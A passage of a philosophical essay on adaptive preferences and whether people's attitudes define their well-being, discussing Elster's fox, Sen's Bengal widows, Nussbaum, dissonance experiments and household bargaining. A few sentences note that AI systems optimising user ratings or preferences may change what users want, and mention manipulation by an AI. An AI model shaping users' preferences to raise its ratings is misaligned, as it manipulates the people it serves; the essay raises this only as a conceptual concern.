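# Adaptive preferences: can what people want define what benefits them, from Elster's fox to AI systems that change their users

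## What it means for attitudes to define benefit

An adaptive preference is one that a person has at least partly because the alternatives are or seem unavailable to her. A worker who can find only night shifts may come to like them. A girl whose village has no school may grow up not wanting one. The social theorist Jon Elster named the phenomenon, the economist Amartya Sen described it among the very poor, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made it central to her work on women's lives. Their work made it the basis of the best-known argument against a common idea in economics and philosophy, that a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her. If that idea is right, someone who has grown content with very little seems no worse off for having so little, which many people find hard to believe.

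The dispute is about well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines as what is ultimately good for a person. The entry distinguishes this from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good *for* the painting. Likewise, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. The word "ultimately" excludes things like money, which is good for most people only because of what it brings them.

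To desire something is to want it to be the case, and to prefer something is to want it more than an alternative. Philosophers in this debate often use the two words interchangeably. They also use "satisfied" in a sense that doesn't require feeling satisfied. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke counts a preference as satisfied if the world matches what the person prefers. If a man wants his estranged brother to recover from an illness, the recovery satisfies that desire even if the man never hears of it.

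"Want" has two senses as well. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. The difference matters because we can't tell from choices alone whether someone's preferences have adapted. Suppose a woman's feasible set, meaning the options she can in fact choose among, contains only one job, and she takes it. If she still longs for a different one, she is putting up with her situation and her preferences haven't changed. They have adapted only if the longing fades, or if she comes to like the job because she could get no other.

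### Two kinds of theory, and a man without friends

Subjectivism about well-being holds that something benefits a person only because of her own attitudes to it, such as desire or endorsement. The standard example is the desire theory, which says that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective theories hold that some things, typically friendship and knowledge, benefit a person whether or not she wants them.

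The two kinds of theory agree about most lives, because most people want friends and want to understand things, but they disagree about some unusual ones. Suppose a retired bookkeeper lives alone, spends his days on a model railway, and neither has nor wants friends. If friendship is good for people regardless of what they want, he is missing something. Subjectivists think he is not, because friendship would not benefit a man with no interest in it. They can also explain why friendship looked like a universal good, because virtually everybody desires it, as Heathwood points out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016).

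The bookkeeper could have had either of two pasts. In one, he never cared for company. In the other, he wanted friends badly for twenty years, failed to make any, and one day noticed that he had stopped minding. His present attitudes are the same in both cases, so the simplest subjectivism, which defines benefit by those attitudes alone, gives the same verdict on both. Many people who would be content to leave the first man as he is feel uneasy about the second. Others think both men are missing out, whatever their pasts. The uneasy want a theory that takes account of where a preference came from, while the others want one that takes account of what the man lacks.

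### Why subjectivism attracts people

Part of the attraction is respect for persons, since it seems presumptuous for anyone else to tell the bookkeeper that his life is going badly. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Heathwood quotes, called his version of the view the principle of preference autonomy. It holds that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

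A related worry, that objective theories impose alien values, is weaker than it looks. A philosopher who draws up a list of goods may well include what philosophers enjoy. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so a person can consistently hold that the bookkeeper would be better off with friends and that nobody may interfere with how he lives. An objective theorist can even include running one's own life on the list. Anyone who mainly fears paternalism can adopt a principle against interference without accepting subjectivism.

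The better reason for subjectivism is the thought that something can be good for a person only if it matters to her. It is hard to see how things she doesn't care about could make her life go better for her. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Heathwood also cites, held that nothing is good in itself for a person unless it would appeal to him to some extent if he were rational and informed about it. James Griffin, another philosopher of well-being, gave the example that caviar wouldn't benefit him now because he hasn't acquired the taste for it.

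But Railton's point doesn't establish subjectivism, because a hybrid theory can respect it too. Some philosophers hold that friendship benefits people because of what friendship is, but only if they want or enjoy it. This hybrid theory also faces some of the problems discussed below, since it implies that a good doesn't benefit a person who has learned not to want it and would not enjoy it.

### Attitudes as evidence and attitudes as the definition

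The claim that a person's wants matter for judging her well-being can mean two different things. Her wants may be decent *evidence* of what benefits her, because she knows her own life and has usually thought about it more than anyone else has. Or her wants may be what *makes* something a benefit, so that there is no further fact for them to be evidence of.

In 1920 the economist A.C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He needed something he could measure, so he used what people would pay as a measure of their desires, and their desires as evidence of their states of mind. On Heathwood's account, later welfare economists dropped the states of mind and treated preference satisfaction as constituting well-being. They could keep much the same measurements, but as measures of preference satisfaction rather than of states of mind.

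Both positions still have defenders. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports theories in which informed preferences define welfare, and contrasts them with the evidential account of the philosophers of economics Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson. On the evidential account, an economist can use preferences as evidence of well-being without any theory of what well-being is, provided that people are pursuing their own interests and judge them reasonably well. An old idea, found in Aristotle, supports this account. He thought that wants follow beliefs about what is good, and people do mostly want to write a great novel because they think it would be a good thing to have done. If he was right, wants seem to be fallible evidence of what is good.

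Adaptation causes different problems depending on whether attitudes are evidence of benefit or define it. If they are evidence, an adapted attitude is misleading in the way a thermometer stuck at 37 degrees is, and the remedy is to find out how often this happens and to look for other evidence. Frequency matters a great deal here, because someone who uses preferences as evidence can live with a few bad cases. If attitudes define benefit, there is no separate fact about benefit that they could misrepresent. The theory then implies that a person with adapted attitudes is doing fine, and if the person is not, the theory is wrong. How often this happens hardly matters, because a single clear counterexample, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute the theory.

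Some arithmetic shows how the wrong verdict arises. On one common version of the desire theory, a life is as good as the sum of its satisfied desires minus its frustrated ones, with stronger desires counting for more. Suppose a woman wants enough to eat with strength 6, schooling with strength 5 and wages of her own with strength 4, and gets only the food. Her total is 6 − 5 − 4 = −3. If she then stops wanting schooling and wages, her total rises to 6, though nothing around her has changed. Giving her all three while she still wanted them would have brought it to 15, so on this theory changing her circumstances benefits her more than changing her desires. But if she lost the other two desires and also came to want her daily meals with strength 15, her total would also be 15 and that advantage would disappear.

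Zinke takes this to its limit with an imaginary preference adjustment machine, which deletes every unsatisfied preference a person has and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If only the amount of preference satisfaction matters, everyone should use the machine. Zinke still thinks changing preferences is sometimes acceptable. Parents whose daughter longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice might do well to interest her in painting. The obvious rule is to satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only when they can't be satisfied, but Zinke argues that preference satisfaction alone doesn't justify this rule. The justification seems to depend on a different value, something like a person's being the author of her own wants.

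### The argument in premises

With these pieces in place, the argument from adaptive preferences runs as follows.

1. Something benefits a person only because of her own attitudes to it.
2. People's attitudes can adapt to deprivation, to the point where they no longer want what they lack.
3. So a deprived person who has adapted in this way, and is content, is not badly off.
4. But she is badly off.
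5. So premise 1 is false: attitudes do not define benefit.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. To persuade a subjectivist, the premise has to be convincing by itself, as a judgement about a particular person in a particular life. An objective theorist who says that the woman is badly off because schooling is good for people whether or not they want it is assuming the conclusion. This is why the literature relies so heavily on cases. The cases also have to leave out any hardship that the person minds. A woman who no longer wants an education but is often hungry and hates being hungry is badly off on any subjectivist's view, because her life frustrates one of her attitudes.

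A second complication is that being badly off can be confused with being badly treated. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), named after the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour, Jon Elster was asking about justice and social choice. He asked why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion for choosing between options when the options may already have shaped the wants. A subjectivist could agree that it shouldn't be, and that a society which leaves girls without schools wrongs them, and still hold that the contented woman's life is going well for her. Anyone who finds premise 4 convincing should check whether that is because they think she is badly off or because they think she has been badly treated.

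The replies differ in which step they attack.

- Some subjectivists amend premise 1 so that only idealised preferences count, meaning what the person would want if she were better informed and reasoned well.
- Others amend premise 1 with an autonomy condition: a preference counts towards a person's good only if it is her own in some specified sense.
- Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, rejects both amendments and denies step 3, arguing that actual attitudes already explain why her well-being should not stop at the fulfilment of the adapted ones.
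- Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), gives grounds for denying premise 4 in many cases, since many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing by the person's own appraisal.
- Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, denies that premise 2 can do the explaining: if the preferences in the usual examples are problematic, it isn't because they are adaptive.
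- Objective theorists accept the whole argument and give up premise 1, though Nussbaum for one also resists the opposite extreme, which she calls platonism, where people's desires count for nothing.

Builders of AI systems face the same choice when they decide what "serving the user" means. Many adopt an attitude-based target, an aim defined by what users want, approve of or rate highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises one version, in which a system serves a person by acting to satisfy her preferences as fully as possible. A builder who treats high ratings as evidence of benefit has a reason to look for cases where they mislead, but one who defines benefit by them has nothing to check them against.

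## The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a fox half dead with hunger sees ripe-looking grapes high on a trellis. He can't reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. Elster first based an argument on the story in a chapter for Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*, and expanded it in his book the following year. He was criticizing utilitarianism, which judges actions and policies by the total welfare they produce. The version he addressed measures welfare by how far people get what they want.

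Suppose a utilitarian official has to decide who gets the grapes. The official asks the fox, learns that he thinks they are sour, and concludes that excluding him would not make him worse off. But the fox thinks they are sour because he is convinced that he won't get any. The official is justifying the exclusion by an attitude that the exclusion produced. In such a case, Elster wrote in *Sour grapes*, it is "difficult to justify the allocation by invoking his preferences".

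The official cannot detect the circle with his method. Sen and Williams suggest thinking of a moral principle as a limit on what information may count, and utilitarianism allows very little. Once the official has recorded how satisfied each person is, he discards all other facts about them, including how the fox came to have a low opinion of grapes.

In his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton finds two complaints against utilitarianism in the book. One is that utilitarianism may give no guidance. If a town's residents will come to prefer whatever the council builds, a library and a swimming pool will satisfy them equally, so counting satisfied preferences can't help the council choose. The other is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

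A subjectivist about well-being has to answer only the claim that the fox himself is worse off without the grapes, even though he no longer wants them.

### A fox who makes no mistake

The fable is a poor example of that claim, though, because the fox is wrong that the grapes are sour. Holton points this out and describes a better case, in which the fox stops wanting the grapes, or comes to want not to eat them, without any false belief about how they taste. Elster seems to have seen the problem too. One of the epigraphs to his chapter in *Sour grapes* is a remark that the fox's line would be good Buddhism if he hadn't reached it through an illusion about the grapes.

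The mistake matters because it gives subjectivists an easy reply. Suppose a man who couldn't afford university now insists that graduates learn nothing there. He might want to go if he saw what they learn, so a subjectivist can say that his present indifference rests on an error and shouldn't count. But suppose another man knows exactly what university offers, thinks it a fine thing for people who like it, and stopped wanting it at about the time he found out what it cost. He has no error to correct, so if he is badly off for not having gone, it isn't because he was mistaken about universities.

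Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes these two men and adds a third. The first man has sour grapes in the strict sense, because he has distorted his beliefs about the world to suit his situation. The second has given up a desire that was doing him no good, which Breakey calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. The third works up a dislike of universities and dwells on their defects, but he still wants to go and would drop the pretence if he were offered a place.

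Breakey thinks that much of what Elster describes is the third man's condition. If so, it threatens subjectivism much less than it seemed to, because a man who still wants to go to university has a frustrated desire, whatever he tells people. Only the second man is a clear counterexample, and only if we are sure that he is badly off.

### What Elster sets apart from adaptation

Elster himself defined adaptive preferences narrowly, as desires that change without the person's awareness, through what he called a drive. He spent much of the chapter distinguishing this process from others that resemble it.

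Learning is the process most easily confused with adaptive preference formation. Someone who tries both city and country life and settles on the country has also changed her preferences after her circumstances changed. Elster tells the two apart by whether the change reverses. According to Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*, he thought that preferences based on experience are likely to be irreversible, while a person with adaptive preferences likes city life in the city and country life in the country, and would switch again if she moved back.

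Habit is a problem for the test. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, observes that habit can be as irreversible as learning and looks much the same from outside. He asks whether a farmer who once worked in the city and returned to the land out of nostalgia is well informed about both lives or just addicted to one. Mongin also complains that Elster does not distinguish between where a person is and what she is able to do, either of which a preference might depend on. His example is a man who wants to be in Paris when he is in London and in London when he is in Paris. The man can take a train at any time, so his options never change. The same is true of the city and the country, unless something stops the person from moving.

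Precommitment works in the opposite direction from adaptation. The fox's preferences change after his feasible set shrinks, whereas Ulysses shrinks his own feasible set to protect the preferences he already has. He expects the sirens' song to lure him, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast.

In character planning, a person wants to change her own desires and deliberately does so, whereas the fox's desire changed without a plan. Elster's models are Stoic and Buddhist disciplines, but a more ordinary example is a runner with a ruined knee. She decides that it would be better to love swimming than to keep missing running, so she joins a swimming club and makes herself go until she looks forward to it.

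Wishful thinking changes a person's view of her situation but not her desire. An office worker whose firm has passed her over three times may become convinced that she will get the next promotion. If she had adapted, she would have stopped wanting it. Taken literally, the fox of the fable also changes his view of the facts, since he decides that the grapes are sour, which is another reason to think he is a poor example of adaptive preference. Nussbaum doubts that the distinction between wishful thinking and adaptation is as sharp as Elster needs. If wanting a promotion partly consists in seeing it as worth having, then a change in how the worker sees it is also a change in what she wants.

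Finally, in manipulation, somebody else deliberately changes what a person wants. Nussbaum quotes John Stuart Mill's charge that men wanted willing subordinates as well as obedient ones, and so "turned the whole force of education to effect their purpose". Nobody set out to put Elster's fox off grapes, so manipulation raises questions that the fox's case does not, including when the manipulator is an AI system.

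### Being free to do otherwise

These distinctions define adaptation, but they don't help much in judging a particular person whose history we can't see. For such cases Elster offered a test, which Nussbaum quotes from the 1982 chapter. If I want to do something and am free either to do it or not, then necessity can't have shaped my want. A woman who wants to work nights passes the test if her hospital would also let her work days. The fox who wants to leave the grapes alone fails it, because he can't do anything else.

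Elster went on to measure freedom in the same way. Other things being equal, a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things that she wants to do, is free to do, and is free not to do. The last condition solves a problem that people still face when they try to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer. Some of them rank a set by how much the person values the options in it. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* explains that such measures conflict with the intuition that adapting to constraints doesn't make anyone freer. They imply that a prisoner would become freer by growing fond of his cell, whereas on Elster's measure he wouldn't, because he isn't free to leave.

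Elster claimed only that passing the test rules out adaptation. Failing it doesn't prove that a preference is adaptive. Someone who loves her home town and can't afford to leave it fails the test, though she might have loved it just as much if she were rich.

Even that is doubtful when the options have changed recently. A woman of forty who grew up without a school may have no wish to attend the free evening classes her town has just opened. She is free to enrol and free not to, so she passes the test, but her lack of interest may well come from the thirty-odd years when there were no classes to enrol in.

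Elster could reply that an adaptive preference would have reversed when the classes opened, so hers must be a habit, but I doubt that this helps him against the subjectivist. If her interest in school had returned at once, a subjectivist could suspect that it had been there all along, like the third man's wish to go to university. It might instead have disappeared and returned. But a desire has most plainly gone when it doesn't come back, and Elster's definition tends to exclude those cases. Nussbaum notes that Sen's examples, unlike Elster's, include lifelong habituation, and that most of the interesting cases about women are of that kind. The broader definition of an adaptive preference includes these cases because it doesn't require that the change would reverse.

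### Discontent and the industrial revolution

Elster's main historical case is the industrial revolution, which made many people discontented even as it made more things possible. Under feudalism, people didn't aspire to political equality or material comfort. Once industry made these seem possible, they wanted them, resented not having them, and in some places revolted.

Mongin sets out the comparison using three situations: the pre-industrial world, the industrial society that people got, and a fairer industrial society that they could imagine but not yet have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaver's satisfaction with her old village life was 6. In the mill town she is better fed, but she rates her life at 4 because she keeps comparing it with the fairer society, which she would rate at 9. A utilitarian who compares her satisfaction before and after concludes that industry made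 her worse off. Elster thought she had gained something this comparison leaves out. She can now imagine a better life than any she can get, which is some evidence that she doesn't just want whatever is available to her.

One of Mongin's two objections is that the weaver has to put a value on a society that has never existed, and it isn't clear how she could do that or how anyone else could find out what value she chose. This seems right if she has to rate whole societies on a scale. But she can want a shorter working day without doing that, and much of the discontent was about things like that.

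His other objection is that Elster's marks of autonomy conflict in this example. Wanting something better than the best available option counts in favour of autonomy. But Elster also tentatively proposed that a change in what is available shouldn't reverse a strict preference between two other options, and the industrial revolution did reverse people's preference between the old life and the new one. Elster could reply that people had learned something by living in both worlds. Perhaps they had, but that reply depends on telling learning from adaptation, and the test of reversibility can't do that reliably enough.

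### Giving up on flying

As a child you may have wanted to fly like a bird, found out that you couldn't, and eventually stopped wanting to. Nussbaum argues that this has the same structure as the fox's change of heart. You responded to what was possible, you didn't plan to, and you were never free to do otherwise. Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to be basketball stars but don't grow tall enough. Most of them eventually give up the ambition, and it is usually good that they do.

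Elster suggested that we can measure a person's autonomy by how many things he wants to do but isn't free to do. On that measure, an adult who still longs to fly is to that extent more autonomous than one who stopped wanting to. Nussbaum attributes this view to a romantic liking for striving and yearning. She thinks the person who gave up on flying differs from the feudal peasant because the peasant gave up political equality and a decent standard of living, which are central goods that people have a right to, while flying is not. Elster doesn't have the theory of which goods matter that he would need to draw this distinction.

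I think Elster has a better answer than Nussbaum allows. He was asking when wants can justify a social choice, and nobody chooses whether people can fly. There is no policy that losing the desire to fly could justify, so it is harmless that necessity caused the loss. But people maintained feudalism and could have changed it. Elster can therefore distinguish the peasant from someone who stopped wanting to fly, without a list of goods, by asking whether anyone could have lifted the constraint.

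The answer works for flying but less well for opera. Say a national conservatoire trains ten singers a year, and a girl who would have come eleventh loses interest in singing. The ministry could have paid for another place. Her preference adapted to a limit that people set and could have changed, yet most of us wouldn't consider her case nearly as serious as the peasant's. The difference seems to be how much the missing option matters. Elster's own measure of freedom refers to the "importance" of what a person wants to do, and he can't judge importance by her present wants, because adaptation changes those. He could use her earlier wants, or what people in general want, but Nussbaum is right that some standard is needed.

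However, her objection creates a problem for the argument against subjectivism. If adaptation is often healthy, the fact that a preference is adaptive doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. The objection to the peasant's contentment must then rest on the value of what he lacks. An objective theorist can accept this, but a subjectivist will want a case that convinces her without assuming an objective theory, and neither the fox nor the bird is such a case.

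### Getting over it on purpose

In *Sour Grapes and Character Planning* (1992), the philosopher Luc Bovens took up another weak point in Elster's account, the distinction Elster most wanted to draw between sour grapes and character planning. The Stoic and the fox both end up wanting what they can have because something else was out of reach. Elster's answer is that the Stoic chose to change what he wanted, whereas the fox did not.

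Most real cases fall between unconscious adaptation and a deliberate Stoic regime. Breakey mentions people who tell themselves to grow up, burn their old photographs, or force themselves out of the house after a love affair. They know roughly what they are doing and why, and that much awareness seems enough to give them some autonomy. Breakey concludes that most cases of giving up a hopeless desire are autonomous to some extent, even by Elster's standards.

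Character planning also tends to rely on the mechanism that Elster contrasts it with. He came to think that he had overestimated how far people can choose their characters. Some states can't be reached by aiming at them directly. An insomniac can't fall asleep by trying to, and trying to stop wanting something can fail in the same way. So a sensible planner works indirectly, as the runner does when she joins the swimming club and waits. Mongin discusses a soldier who asks for a posting to the front partly because he hopes that combat will make him braver. The soldier chooses the situation deliberately, as a Stoic would, but it then changes him in ways he doesn't control, much as the fox's situation changes the fox.

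Elster did propose a difference that one might observe. Sour grapes usually lower a person's opinion of what she can't have, while character planning tends to raise her opinion of what she can. Suppose the fox at first values grapes at 8 and blackberries at 5. He could come to value grapes at only 2, or blackberries at 11. Either way, blackberries end up ahead by 3. Mongin points out that ordinary utility theory can't easily express the contrast, because it has no absolute zero against which to measure whether grapes fell or blackberries rose. This is more of a problem for economists than for Elster, since a friend who listens to the fox talk about grapes could probably tell which had happened.

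In Elster's defence, a distinction can survive borderline cases. The more a person contributes to changing her wants, the more her new wants are plausibly her own. Later subjectivists have tried to turn this idea into an autonomy condition.

Elster's distinction between deliberate and blind changes in desire may not settle how well someone's life is going. A prisoner serving a long sentence might use Stoic exercises to teach himself to want nothing outside his cell. Unlike the fox, he would be changing his desires on purpose. Many people will admire him and still think he is badly off, so they can't hold that deliberate planning is what makes the difference to well-being. Someone who thinks he has escaped the harm of prison will find Elster's distinction more useful.

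### Whether people really do this

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes Elster's mechanism as a non-conscious reaction to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes, and in particular of wanting what one can't get. The evidence so far has been a fable, some history, and imaginary cases, but psychologists have been testing for dissonance since the 1950s.

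In Jack Brehm's classic experiment, published in 1956 as *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, 225 female students rated eight household goods, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio. Each student then chose one of two items to take home and rated the goods again. When the choice was close, the rating of the chosen item tended to rise and that of the rejected item to fall. For half a century, psychologists took this as evidence that the choice itself had changed the students' preferences.

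M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the gap would widen even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose a student's real liking for the toaster is 6 and for the lamp 4, but she first rates both at 5. She will probably choose the toaster, because she does like it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will probably be closer to 6 and 4. The gap has grown from 0 toward 2, but her choice only revealed which item she already liked more. To check this, Chen and Risen had some participants rate the items twice before choosing. The gap between the item they later chose and the one they rejected still widened between the two ratings, though the choice couldn't have caused it.

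Later experimenters found ways around the problem. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan had people choose between two holiday destinations that they believed had flashed up too briefly to read. The screen had shown only meaningless characters, so their picks couldn't reflect what they already liked. Even so, they afterwards gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen. In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman pooled 43 studies that avoid the artefact, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, which is moderate by the usual conventions in psychology.

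So choosing does seem to change preferences. But unlike the fox, Brehm's students could have had the item they turned down, so they had the freedom that Elster's test requires. In the blind-choice study, the effect disappeared when a computer made the choice. If people adjust their preferences mainly to justify their own decisions, the effect is weak evidence about people who never had a decision to make.

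*Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?* (2020), by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, reports six experiments with 1,304 participants. In the basic design, people took a practice round of a test, and the experimenters randomly told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly. Participants then predicted how happy a top score on the next round would make them. Those told they had done badly expected less happiness than those told they had done well. But when they did get a top score, they were about as happy as everyone else.

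These results are good evidence that people, like the fox in the fable, underestimate how good something would be when they think it is out of reach. They are weaker evidence about the man who stops wanting university with full knowledge of what he is giving up, because the failed participants made a wrong prediction, and a subjectivist can discount preferences that rest on bad predictions. The setback was also only a few minutes old and concerned a test score. People who have gone without food, health or schooling for most of their lives might adapt much more thoroughly or in a different way, and researchers can't test that by giving participants false test results.

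## The widows of Bengal who did not call themselves ill

Amartya Sen's examples are about people who have been deprived for most of their lives, and the best known comes from Bengal. Famine struck the province in 1943, although there was no less food per head than in earlier years. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argues that such famines happen when people lose the means to get food, for instance because labourers lose their work or their wages fall behind food prices. In 1944, investigators near Calcutta asked people about their health. Nussbaum, retelling the case, reports that 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did. The figure for the men may cover only those who answered "indifferent", in which case their total was somewhat higher, though still about half.

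The investigators probably belonged to the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health, which surveyed Singur that year. In their history of Indian health statistics, *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017), Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap call this the first survey of public health. Lal and Seal published the report as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949).

### How ill the widows were

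The widows are an example of adaptation only if their health was worse than they reported, and the two percentages can't establish that on their own.

Sen also examined whether women had survived India's famines better than men. British officials thought so, and a survey of the 1943 famine seemed to support them. Its interviewers asked people who were receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died, and the answers included more men than women. But women were probably overrepresented among those people, because officials were wary of feeding able-bodied men. A woman usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family, since it includes her husband, so the survey would have found more dead men even if the famine had killed both sexes equally. More complete data suggest that the sex ratio of the famine deaths was much the same as in normal years, so there is little reason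 to think that women fared better.

The evidence about widows in particular is more recent. *Debt, shame, and survival* (Mohindra, Haddad and Narayana, 2012) cites studies from the 1990s which suggest that Indian widows are poorer and more likely to die. The reasons it gives are that a widow may have trouble finding work or claiming her husband's property, his family often gives her little support, and some people regard her as bad luck. So many Bengali widows in 1944 were probably in poor health, but that doesn't show that they were in worse health than the widowers, because losing a spouse seems to be bad for men too.

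Age might also explain part of the gap. The Kerala village council area where Mohindra and colleagues worked had 759 widows and only 90 widowers, and they note that widows in Kerala seldom remarry. If younger widowers in Bengal remarried and younger widows didn't, the men who were still widowers in 1944 would have been older on average than the widows, and so probably sicker.

But the widows' figure is suspicious even without a comparison. It would mean that only one in forty of them was in less than good health in rural Bengal just after a famine, and it is much more likely that their answers were incomplete.

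### Cutting desires to shape

The widows fit a general pattern that Sen describes. People who have been deprived for a long time may be used to inequality, may not know that things could change, may have lost hope, or may think that the social order is legitimate. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, which "can help to save one from serious disappointment and frustration". Judged by happiness or satisfied desire, their lives will seem to have little wrong with them. Sen thinks this counts against such measures, because someone who is underfed or overworked is deeply deprived, however well she scores.

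Using this measure to allocate public services is also unfair to the widow. Suppose she and a widower have the same fever, and a doctor has time to visit only one of them. The widower's desire for treatment has strength 8. The widow has never had a doctor's visit and doesn't expect one, so hers has strength 2. An official who maximises satisfied desire sends the doctor to the widower, and will do the same next month, because past neglect has taught the widow to ask for less.

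A subjectivist can agree that the official is wrong without changing their view of what benefits the widow. But Sen also thinks the widow is worse off than her desires suggest. He proposes to judge her well-being by her capabilities, meaning what she is able to do or be, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading and writing, and appearing in public without shame. He argues that sickness and hunger are bad for a person whether or not she is inclined to answer questions about her welfare.

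That is true, but it isn't an argument against subjectivism, because a woman with a fever nearly always minds it, even if she tells an interviewer that she is fine. The difficult cases for a subjectivist are deprivations that a person has no feelings about, such as never having learned to read.

Some of the states of mind that Sen lists also trouble subjectivists more than others. A woman who doesn't know that her illness is curable may want the cure as soon as she hears of it, so a subjectivist who counts idealised preferences can say that she is badly off. If she has lost hope, she may still want a cure that she no longer expects. And if she thinks it right that her brother eats first, she may still be hungry and dislike being hungry. The real problem for subjectivists is a woman who knows what she is missing and still doesn't want it. Sen's description leaves open how many of the deprived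 are like that.

### People who never wanted the thing

Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but many of the people Sen describes have never wanted what they lack. A subjectivist can say that the fox is badly off by his own earlier standards, because his wish for grapes was his own and he lost it through bad luck. But if a woman's family has taught her since childhood that she needs no schooling, the subjectivist has no earlier wish to appeal to.

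Sen thinks that women's views of their own interests can change sharply when they take part in politics or find paid work outside the home. Suppose a woman who was indifferent to education at twenty joins a union at forty and comes to want an education badly. A subjectivist can't say that her new desire shows what would have been good for her all along, or that it is more accurate than her earlier indifference, since subjectivists think there was no separate fact for either to be accurate about. The subjectivist needs some other reason to let the woman at forty judge the life she had at twenty.

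Sen's most extreme case is a woman who has no concept of her own welfare. Observers of rural India had reported that a typical village woman, asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. Some writers concluded that the notion of personal welfare doesn't apply in such societies. Sen disagrees, partly because these perceptions vary within a society and change over time, and partly because inequality often lasts by "making allies out of the deprived".

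He also separates a person's well-being from her agency, meaning her pursuit of whatever goals she has. A woman whose goals all concern her family succeeds as an agent when the family prospers, but she may not be doing well herself. Desire theorists have trouble making this distinction. If every desire counts, a woman who eats last and wants only for her sons to eat well is doing very well when they do. Many desire theorists avoid this by counting only desires about the person's own life, but then almost nothing could be good or bad for a woman who has no such desires.

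The case is probably exaggerated, though. Even a woman who has never thought about her own welfare wants her headaches to stop. But she may not be used to treating such wants as reasons for other people to do something.

### How small claims become small shares

That habit matters a great deal when families divide things up. Sen argues that women's perceptions of their interests are a poor guide to their well-being but still affect it, because they influence what each family member gets. He starts from a model by the mathematician John Nash in which two people can both gain by cooperating. Each has a breakdown position, which is what she would have if they failed to agree. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of their gains over these positions as large as possible.

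Suppose, with invented numbers, that a husband and wife can grow 12 sacks of rice together and none apart. If each cares only about his or her own rice, the product of their gains is largest when they take 6 sacks each (6 × 6 = 36). Now suppose the wife values each sack her husband gets as much as a quarter of a sack for herself. If she takes *x* sacks, her gain as she sees it is *x* + (12 − *x*)/4, and his is 12 − *x*. The product is now largest when *x* = 4, so she gets 4 sacks and he gets 8.

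She counts her gain as 4 + 8/4 = 6, the same as when she cared only about herself and took half of the rice. A measure based on her perceived interests therefore shows no loss, though she has a third less to eat. A desire theorist may reply that she really does care about her husband's dinner, and that getting what she cares about is good for her. This is plausible for ordinary affection, but less so if she values his dinner above hers only because everyone around her does.

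Sen adds that these effects accumulate. Whoever does better in one round of bargaining tends to get more schooling and better-paid work, and so has a stronger breakdown position in the next. The same can happen between generations. A girl who gets less schooling than her brother will probably have less to bargain with when she marries, and may ask for less on her daughter's behalf.

### Kerala, Bihar and the United States

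The comparison between widows and widowers does not include a measure of how healthy they actually were. In *Health*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, Sen (2002) uses longevity as such a measure and compares it with how much illness people report. As Srinivasan and colleagues quote him, Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state, and also by far the highest rate of reported illness. People in Bihar have short lives, poor schools and poor medical care, but their rates of reported illness are among the lowest. Compared disease by disease, Americans report even more illness than Keralans do.

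Mohindra and colleagues give life expectancy in Kerala as 76 years for women and 70 for men, compared with 61 and 60 in India as a whole. Reported illness is not a good measure of health, because the places where people live longest also report the most illness.

Sen's explanation is that schooling and medical care help people notice that they are ill. Where doctors are scarce, people may mistake a treatable condition for a natural state of the body. Medical care can therefore reduce illness while increasing complaints about it.

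Other explanations are compatible with Sen's. People who live longer have more years in which to get arthritis or heart disease, so Kerala may have more illness to report. Srinivasan and colleagues summarise a study of the state in which the demographer Dilip found that the odds of reporting an ailment were about four times as high for people over 60 as for younger adults. He also suggested that access to health care could create artificial differences in reported illness, presumably because someone who has seen a doctor has a diagnosis to report.

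Sen may be right about Bihar, but his explanation concerns what people believe about their health. A man there who thinks everyone coughs all winter is mistaken about his lungs, but he might want to be rid of the cough as much as anyone in Kerala. The fact that he rarely complains doesn't show that he has stopped wanting to be well.

### Whether the poor really complain less

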